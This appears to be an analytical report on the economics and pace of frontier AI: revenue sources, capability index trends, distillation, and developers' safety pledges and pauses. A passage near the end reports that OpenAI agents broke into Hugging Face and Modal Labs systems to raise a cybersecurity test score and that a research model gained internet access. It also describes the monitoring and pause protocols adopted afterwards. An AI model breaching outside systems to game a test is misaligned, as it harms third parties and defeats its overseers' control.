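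Epoch AI identifies five sources of income for these developers. Consumer apps have the most users and some of the thinnest margins. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and earned a gross margin of 4.7%. About 6% of those users paid, a share close to ChatGPT's, but Chinese users pay less. A subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12), compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

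These developers routinely publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and this hurts their API sales. Z.ai offered GLM 5.3 Flash on the marketplace OpenRouter at half price on August 26, 2026, and released the weights the same day. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to the model. By September 15 there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Total use of the model rose by 17% in those 20 days, while Z.ai's share dropped from 88% to 22%.

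Customised systems for governments and companies are more profitable. They brought in 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, at a margin of 48.8%. But each system needs its own installation and maintenance, so the cost per system doesn't fall as the business grows, and Z.ai cut these systems to 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

Licence fees are the newest source of funds. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. It is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their sales. It is doubtful that Moonshot could enforce this, since American copyright law generally requires a human author and an automated process produces the model's weights.

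The last source is indirect. ByteDance's video generator makes short dramas cheap to produce, and the makers of these dramas then buy advertisements on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app. At the peak, makers of AI dramas spent about 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day on ByteDance's platforms. This spending does not appear as model revenue, but it gives ByteDance a reason to keep improving the video generator.

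### Small sales and a short lag

Developers with a tenth of the leaders' revenue are behind, but not as far behind as they should be if research depended closely on sales. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best downloadable model, from Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The six Chinese developers are further behind in revenue. OpenAI's sales alone passed an annual rate of $12 billion in July 2025, 14 months before the six together reached about $11 billion.

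Chinese companies have made up for low AI revenue with bank loans, share sales and the profits of older businesses. Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies and their peers to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 17% of the American figure of roughly $800 billion. Chinese companies are therefore spending more relative to their AI revenue than American companies are. The profits of their older businesses are under strain. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

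Stock market investors have valued the smaller firms highly relative to their revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, lost $680 million in 2025 on revenue of $105 million, yet its shares had risen more than 570% since their listing. At its height the company was worth over $127 billion, about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. Its shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, according to Fortune (2026). The release changed how much investors expected Z.ai to sell in the future, and Christiano thought the hope of future sales would pay for most AI research.

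### Other reasons for the gap

Seven or eight developers are too few for a statistical comparison, and they differ in many ways besides sales. The two with the largest AI revenues have the best models, but the better models may have come first and attracted the customers. Anthropic had almost no revenue when it trained the models that later made it well known. Better research could explain its present lead over Meta as well as better funding could.

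Talent is hard to separate from money. Meta offered higher pay than almost any other company but remains behind on the newest tests. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion because of who worked there. When American officials accused Moonshot of copying, Stimson Center analyst Giulia Neaher told DW that the success of Moonshot's Kimi owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources.

Access to chips also distorts the Chinese comparison. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent spent less on infrastructure in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips. More revenue would not have fixed that immediately. Chinese developers might be closer to the frontier on the same sales if they had free access to Nvidia's best chips. However, the food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese processors. In July, that model matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases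 from February.

Followers can also save money by imitating a leader, since they don't have to repeat all of its experiments. A hedge fund might therefore be able to afford a model half a year behind the frontier, but not one at the frontier. Such a gap can close quickly. In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

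The hardest problem is that these developers did not make their decisions in isolation. None needed AI sales of its own to begin, but each could see that other companies were selling AI. Epoch AI credits ChatGPT's users and revenue with setting off the investment boom in AI computing, in which Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Meta turned its spending sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning billions. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three well-known companies from other parts of China's technology industry that have started building large models to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

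Google funded DeepMind and High-Flyer bought chips before ChatGPT was released, so chatbot sales can't have prompted either investment. The investments ranged from about $100 million to a few billion dollars. Plans to spend more than $100 billion a year came after OpenAI and Anthropic had found customers.

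## Capability measurements and release records

If selling every generation of models makes progress gradual, the best models on sale should have improved in small steps, and people outside the companies should have been able to follow that improvement. Test scores and release dates show roughly how large the steps were. It is harder to find out how far developers' unreleased models are ahead of the ones they sell.

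### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models typically go from failing most of a test to passing nearly all of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. After that, the test can't distinguish a good model from a better one. To track progress for longer, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 tests into one scale, using Ho and colleagues' method. Google DeepMind funded the paper describing the method, and some Google DeepMind staff helped write it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

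The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The score it predicts for a model on a test is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Many models have scores on overlapping sets of tests, so a computer can search for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI requires at least four test results for each model and sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

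Here are the expected scores for two invented tests with a slope of 0.2:

| Model's capability | Easy test (difficulty 130) | Hard test (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 2% |
| 150 | 98% | 12% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 50% |

Although capability rises by the same ten points each time, progress appears to stop on the easy test, while the score on the hard one jumps from 12% to 50%. Real tests show this pattern too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A jump on one test is therefore weak evidence that general capability has jumped.

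A straight line on the index can correspond to exponential growth on another measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means that the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

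### The trend since 2023

The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. The new trend line also started 4.7 points above the old one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration in four measures and found strong evidence of one in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The best description was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. Scores on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which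 are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

The size and date of the change depend on the data. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and found that METR's measure had sped up by only 40%.

The first reasoning models made the two largest gains in the record. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model, and o1 added another 6.0 three months later. The score for o1-mini is uncertain by several points, so the division between the two gains may be wrong, but together they added more than 12 points in six months. Neither gain followed a long wait, as it should have if holding models back caused the largest jumps, which is what the overhang argument predicts. The longest wait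 between records was the 352 days after GPT-4, and it ended with a gain of 0.3 points. The reasoning models improved through a way of training and running models that nobody had yet used on a large scale, and the many chatbots already on the market had not captured those gains.

The record rose above trend again in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI. The trend line from September implied about 168. The result was five months ahead of trend, at the upper edge of the range that Epoch AI considered 90% likely. It beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, by five points, the largest increase in the record since o1.

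Part of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend may come from changes in the scale. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, so old scores change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 when Astra came out. Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by late October, and Astra to 169 by November. If the top of the scale has drifted up by two or three points since Epoch AI drew its trend line, Fable 5.2 was about three months ahead of trend instead of five.

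### The Mythos jump

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software, but did not put the model on general sale.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested Anthropic's claim two months later. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after the announcement, was about three months ahead.

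The general index does not show this. It leaves out many of the cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI's list of record-setting models has no entry for Mythos Preview. That spring, the record passed from GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 with a gain of 0.8 points, one of the smallest in the series. Including the missing tests would have made the change only slightly more visible. If a tenth of all tests measured hacking, and a new model improved by 20 points on those and by 2 on everything else, a simple average would rise by 3.8 points, which could look like a good but ordinary release.

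The jump was uneven even within cybersecurity. Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploitation, which means writing attacks that use a known flaw. Mythos Preview could often write an attack that let the intruder run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do. The evidence that it is better at finding new flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But much of the increase may reflect more searching, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

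People who followed the field closely had some warning. IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to a notable jump in cyber capabilities with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested such capabilities since 2023, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

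Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the earlier trend if one accounts for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that developers' renewed ability to build larger models was "effectively a trend break". If he is right, some of the jump came from scale that developers had left unused while they sold smaller models such as GPT-5. Commercial pressure would then have created an overhang of unrealized gains, which arrived all at once with a larger model. One case cannot establish this, but it counts against the idea that a busy market always takes easy gains as they appear.

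Other skills also improve at different rates. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects such as animation and architectural drawings. Import AI (2026) reports success rates on this index of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, although the three models are within five points of one another on the general index.

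The industry's record is smoother than any one company's. Fable 5 beat the best earlier model by 0.8 points, but it beat Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days before, by almost 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, calling Fable 5 the biggest step he had felt since Opus 4.5. A customer who used only Anthropic's models would have noticed a larger jump than the industry-wide record shows.

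### What a product on sale tells outsiders

Once a model is on sale, millions of people try it on their own work, including tasks no tester thought of. But everyday use reveals less about capability as models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for long or very difficult tasks. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails could fail to notice a large advance in frontier models.

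Researchers can also buy access and run their own tests without asking the developer for permission. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, a result no one could have inferred from those scores alone. AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows that a government tester can examine a model that isn't on general sale, but only if the developer provides it.

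Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and test results. Epoch AI took many of the figures for its cybersecurity review from system cards, partly because OpenAI runs some of the tests only internally. Developers choose what to report and sometimes change the tests. OpenAI altered the setup of one set of hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, so results from before and after the change cannot be compared directly. Some early tests of Mythos Preview also caused confusion because they used a weaker internal version, which led people to conclude that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

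Incident reports can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of the model that the company based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But incident reports come only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed.

A model may also be able to do more than customers can see in the product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anthropic sells it to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and offers it as Mythos to organisations it has approved. Fable's customers can judge its coding themselves, but must rely on Anthropic, AISI or an approved organisation to learn how well the underlying model can hack.

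### The gap between internal and released models

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model was the first to find and combine flaws in real software on its own. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give only chosen partners the strongest version of this ability. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* recalls that OpenAI had been previewing Astra's mathematical results for weeks before release. By the time customers could use the model, it had helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for many years.

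Anthropic had similar results before it released Fable 5.2. The model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and written a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Outsiders learned about these results because the companies wanted to publicise them, but the companies could as easily have kept them private.

Announcement dates give a lower limit on the delay between a developer having a model and releasing it generally, because the developer's staff must have had the model before it was announced. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the first model of its class on general sale. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

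The best available measure of the gap is one of ability, and it comes from Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an internal Anthropic model scores 186.3 on the company's own version of the ECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model on sale. At 14 points a year, that 6.9-point lead would equal about six months of progress. However, Anthropic's version scores Fable 5.2 higher than Epoch AI's does, so each of its points may represent a smaller gain in ability.

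Anthropic's releases suggest a shorter lead. Lifland notes that the gap is about as large as the step from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 by October 23, so a step of that size recently took three months at most. The internal model was therefore probably between a few weeks and six months ahead of what customers could buy. Anthropic may change the model before release or never sell it, so this estimate is not a forecast of when customers will get it.

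Nobody can yet say whether the gap is growing, because developers don't routinely publish the date on which staff began using each model. According to a calculation in a reply to Lifland, the internal model is about as capable as Anthropic's next release would be if the company kept up its recent pace. That looks more like an ordinary backlog of unreleased work than a growing secret lead, but it is only one observation of one company.

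Restricting a model does not keep its abilities rare for long. In November, seven months after Anthropic announced its restricted model Mythos Preview, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, had written working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The test was controlled, and GLM 5.3 worked backwards from published security fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding new flaws.

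### Shorter intervals between releases

Developers now release models far more often than they did before AI products earned much money. The table gives averages calculated from the dates in Epoch AI's data, except for the first row, which starts with the opening of OpenAI's API.

| Releases | Period | Average interval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | June 2020 – March 2023 | 1,006 (one interval) |
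| Records on the index, GPT-4 to o1-mini | March 2023 – September 2024 | 110 |
| Records on the index, o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | September 2024 – June 2026 | 53 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2023 – February 2025 | 119 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | May 2025 – July 2026 | 71 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | August 2025 – July 2026 | 56 |

The first row exaggerates the contrast, because OpenAI released improved versions of GPT-3 in between, including the one behind ChatGPT. The Anthropic rows are a fairer comparison. They leave out the company's smaller models and the Fable line, and the interval still fell by about 40% while annual revenue grew more than a hundredfold.

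OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records from o1-mini onwards, so a larger number of competitors doesn't explain the shorter intervals between records. Three of the later models raised the record by less than one point, and two of those were "Pro" versions of models that OpenAI already sold. Without those three, the average interval is 65 days, which is still much shorter than before.

Rivals' releases may have pushed developers to release models sooner, but developers can also now improve an existing model through post-training alone. Another reply to Lifland cites a graph published by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 share one pre-training run. Because two products can come from a single run, the time between releases is weak evidence of how long it takes to build a model from scratch.

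### Smaller steps or faster progress?

After September 2024, the interval between records halved but the average gain from each one stayed at about 2.1 points, so progress per year doubled along with the number of releases. If developers had only divided the same progress among more releases, the average gain would have halved.

Frequent releases could make progress look faster than it is, because they leave less time for the best model on sale to go out of date. The effect is small. That model is typically half a release interval old, so cutting the interval from 110 to 53 days makes it about four weeks newer. At the current pace, this adds about one point, and only once. Epoch AI checked for the same problem by drawing straight lines between records and still found the acceleration.

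Frequent releases made each step in capability smaller. At 14 points a year, models that arrived every 110 days would each have added about 4 points instead of 2. By the rough comparison with METR's measure, a two-point step lengthens the tasks a model can handle by about a third, and a four-point step by about three-quarters. Each new model therefore surprised users and testers less.

Smaller, more frequent releases help people who can react between one release and the next. A software company can adjust its security tests every two months, but a legislature that needs a year to pass a law faces the same 14 points of progress whether they come in three steps or seven. The releases may also have sped up progress by bringing in revenue and showing researchers where models fail. The scores don't show how much of the progress came from this and how much came from new training methods, which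 arrived in the same years.

What products contributed can't be measured, because there is no frontier that developed without them to compare against. Every model with a reliable score on the index came out after ChatGPT. Epoch AI once extended the scores back to December 2021 but warned that those before 2023 are very uncertain. Comparing developers doesn't solve the problem either. DeepSeek, with a small fraction of the leaders' revenue, released a new or updated model about every 74 days between December 2024 and August 2026, nearly as often as Anthropic. A company evidently doesn't need large sales to release often, but DeepSeek publishes its models in a market that others' products created. Safe Superintelligence would make a better comparison, but it has no score on the index.

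## Evidence on competition between developers

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days apart. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, called the rivalry "all-out war" in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* and said that when either company releases a model, people bet that the other will release one too. Models take months to build, so the close dates don't prove that one release caused the other. Competition for customers should first affect prices, final release dates and the amount of safety testing, which developers can change at short notice.

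### The contest for business customers

Epoch AI extrapolated from Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier growth and expected Anthropic's revenue to pass OpenAI's in August 2026, with a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic was already ahead in the second quarter, with revenue of $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's accounting overstates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to Daily Sabah. But the companies' different treatment of cloud sales can't explain the whole gap. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud platforms, the platforms would have had to keep about 84% of that money to bring Anthropic's revenue down to OpenAI's level.

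OpenAI's second-quarter results disappointed some of its shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. That summer, OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer and combined ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser into one app. It also cut the prices of two of its latest models after corporate customers moved some of their work to cheaper Chinese models.

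Anthropic cut prices too, reducing the price of cache reads by 75% with Fable 5.1, according to 潘's *从“减速”到“加油*, a Chinese article about the two September releases. A cache read reuses text that the model already processed in an earlier request. Coding agents resend much of the same material at every step, so their users gain most from the cut.

Astra won business quickly. Within about two weeks, it had around 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with 8% for Claude Fable, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In one week in September, users of the marketplace OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

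The whole market moves more slowly than these figures suggest. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, while a large company may need months to replace a supplier. The Ramp figures compare two models, not two companies, and 潘 reports that many of Anthropic's business customers had chosen its cheaper Opus 5 over Fable 5. Anthropic's total revenue still grew by almost half in the third quarter, although Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of it.

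Some of the competitors also do business with one another. Meta has been among Anthropic's largest customers, but wants to use Anthropic's models less as it develops its own, according to the Reuters report. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Register journalist's warning that Anthropic depends on competitors for much of its computing power. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and offers Gemini as an alternative to Claude. A company that profits from a rival's success has less to lose by coming second, and in the race model described earlier, this makes it more willing to be careful.

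### Cheaper models and a four-month lead

Business customers began to complain about the cost of AI well before Astra came out. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". These complaints are weaker evidence than cancelled orders would be, and Anthropic's sales kept rising after them. OpenAI's price cuts are better evidence that the risk of losing customers to cheaper models was real.

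Many of the cheaper models are open-weight, meaning users can download them. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It averaged eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so gaining eight points would take about seven months, and the lag therefore depends on how one measures it. If an open model matches a four-month-old closed model on the day it comes out, and its developer then releases nothing for three months, customers who want an open model will by then be using one that is seven months behind.

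An open-weight model limits what a closed developer can charge for any task both models do well, so the developer can charge much more only for work the open model can't yet do. Anthropic's executives have argued that continued improvement will let the company keep charging a premium, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*, which cites the New York Times. If they are right, customers pay extra for a model that is ahead of the alternatives, and a developer that stops improving its model will gradually lose that extra income, however good the model is. This pressure to keep improving is the clearest way product revenue intensifies the race between developers.

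### How distillation shortens a lead

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer that wants to catch up can do it like this:

1. It sends the leader's model a large number of questions and tasks, through the API or ordinary accounts.
2. It saves the answers, with any visible reasoning.
3. It discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
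4. It trains its own model to produce answers like those that remain.

The copier does not get the leader's weights and still needs a capable model of its own to train, but it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments.

The answers a developer extracts from a rival's model are themselves cheap. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output price, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accuses MiniMax of extracting would cost $195,000 if each reply had 1,000 tokens, and just under $2 million if replies were ten times as long. Both sums are far less than the roughly $140 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in nine months of 2025.

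To see how copying changes a leader's incentives, suppose Northfield finishes a model that earns an extra $1 billion of profit a month until a rival matches it. A rival would need ten months from the day Northfield finished if it worked alone, but only four if it used distillation, which it couldn't start until Northfield put the model on sale.

| Northfield waits before release | Extra profit without distillation ($ billion) | Extra profit with distillation ($ billion) |
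|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 10 | 4 |
| 3 months | 7 | 4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 4 |
| 8 months | 2 | 2 |

Distillation makes it cheaper to withhold a model. Without it, every month of waiting costs Northfield $1 billion. Distillation lets Northfield hold the model back for six months and still earn the full $4 billion later, while its researchers use the model to build the next one.

Distillation also rewards faster development. To charge a premium continuously, Northfield now has to release a better model every four months instead of every ten. But it might decide that competing isn't worth the investment. A model that costs $5 billion to develop would lose money if copying cut its revenue from $10 billion to $4 billion. Distillation could therefore reduce spending on new models if copying became fast enough.

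Withholding a model is profitable only if no rival is close to matching it. If another company would reach the same level on its own in two months, Northfield loses half its extra profit by waiting one month. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently been about two months apart, so each has more reason to release than to wait. Both restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities to approved users. This makes those abilities harder to copy, but the companies give security as the reason.

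Nobody has measured how much of the open-weight developers' progress comes from distillation. The gap widened slightly up to June, which suggests that distillation had not let them catch up, though they might have been further behind without it.

### What developers say about racing

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute. He described Anthropic's alternative as a "race to the top", in which companies succeed commercially by competing on safety. But he had concluded in the preceding months that this was no longer enough and that developers must also slow the improvement of their models.

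Only one of the essay's three proposals commits Anthropic to anything, as Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. The company will let outside evaluators work inside its offices. The other two proposals are requests to the rest of the industry.

Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). He and a colleague wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but did not propose that Anthropic stop alone.

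Anthropic had to word its prospectus more carefully than an essay or an interview. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", which means having AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Other evidence best supports the last conclusion, which matches what the company said in June and what Amodei wrote in September. On the first conclusion, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's models write more and more of its code and "increasingly perform our research". However, Anthropic presents this as a danger, because a misaligned model could undermine the research or the training of later models. Anthropic's *When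 AI builds itself* places "closing the loop" at an unspecified future date and warns that it might make losing control of AI more likely. The claim that Anthropic expects to lose without closing the loop is Mowshowitz's paraphrase and deserves less weight than the quoted passages.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers made a similar point in July by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories came from rival companies and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Axios describes their problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, though both would gain from cooperating (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

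Pachocki went further than Anthropic on one point. In a passage that Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety rules and four Californian bills. Such rules would also bind its competitors, so supporting them puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. They can help a large company if smaller ones find compliance harder to afford, and Amodei notes that people have accused Anthropic of seeking rules for that reason.

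### Safety commitments and release dates

Both leading developers account for competitors' actions in their safety policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would not do this lightly and would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

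Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, according to Fortune. Kaplan said the reason was that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has adequately assessed a model's risks, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. They may argue that a model adds relatively little risk because other developers' systems pose the same dangers anyway. If a decision relies heavily on that argument, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board.

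These clauses are the best-documented effect of competition on safety practice, because the companies state the effect themselves. But a laboratory with nothing to sell could make the same argument if it feared that a careless rival would build the most powerful system first, so the competition need not be for customers.

The release of Mythos-class models is harder to interpret. Seven weeks after withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general sale as too dangerous, Anthropic said it would offer models with similar hacking abilities to all customers within weeks, according to *Anthropic plans wide release of Mythos-level AI models in weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Anthropic cited "swift progress" on safeguards, and Bloomberg noted that the company was in heated competition with OpenAI for business customers. Both could explain the decision, since a company that expects large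 sales from a model has good reason to assign more people to its safeguards. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have tested for longer without a rival.

Reuters reported more direct evidence in September, a week after Amodei's essay. Three people told it that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum before selling shares to the public, and one said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic declined to comment. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The report makes it plausible that competition affected the release date, but the sources did not say that Anthropic shortened any test.

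No company in these cases admitted that it cut testing to keep up with a rival. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a company that had would have little reason to disclose it.

Anthropic has also accepted commercial losses for its principles. It refused to give the American government permission for all lawful uses of its models, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. It told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan's account suggests that a safety position can lose a developer customers as well as attract them.

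### Pauses, restricted releases and demanding customers

OpenAI provided the strongest evidence against an unrestrained race. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release and had put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that new monitoring increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about 20%. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this.

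The monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training or evaluation, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later said it had paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

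Some observers doubted the stated reason for the August pause, including one quoted by The Next Web who thought OpenAI wanted to cut spending before offering shares to the public. Two weeks without training would have saved little, because a developer owes the rent under its compute commitments either way, but the suspicion is understandable given that the company's losses had just grown by $3 billion in a quarter. A developer could earn something during a pause by using the machines to serve customers, which would make the pause cheaper but not insincere. Altman also ruled out a share offering in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, though OpenAI's disappointing quarter gave it another reason to wait.

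Anthropic at first said its safeguards made a pause in training unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it had paused some training itself, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. A purely commercial rival would have used those weeks to get ahead.

Neither company stopped for long or gave up a major product. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, about two weeks after announcing its first pause. It limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026) and sold the rest to everyone. This restriction costs little revenue because most customers want help with coding and office work, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than delaying the whole model would be.

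Customers sometimes push AI companies to be more careful. In April 2026, Anthropic faced complaints about quality, prices, security and limited capacity, and OpenAI courted frustrated developers by presenting itself as the steadier supplier, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). This gave both companies a commercial reason to make their products more dependable. But businesses notice an outage or a security breach in their own systems much sooner than a dangerous tendency in a model that an AI company uses only for research.

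### Can a company with large sales afford to pause?

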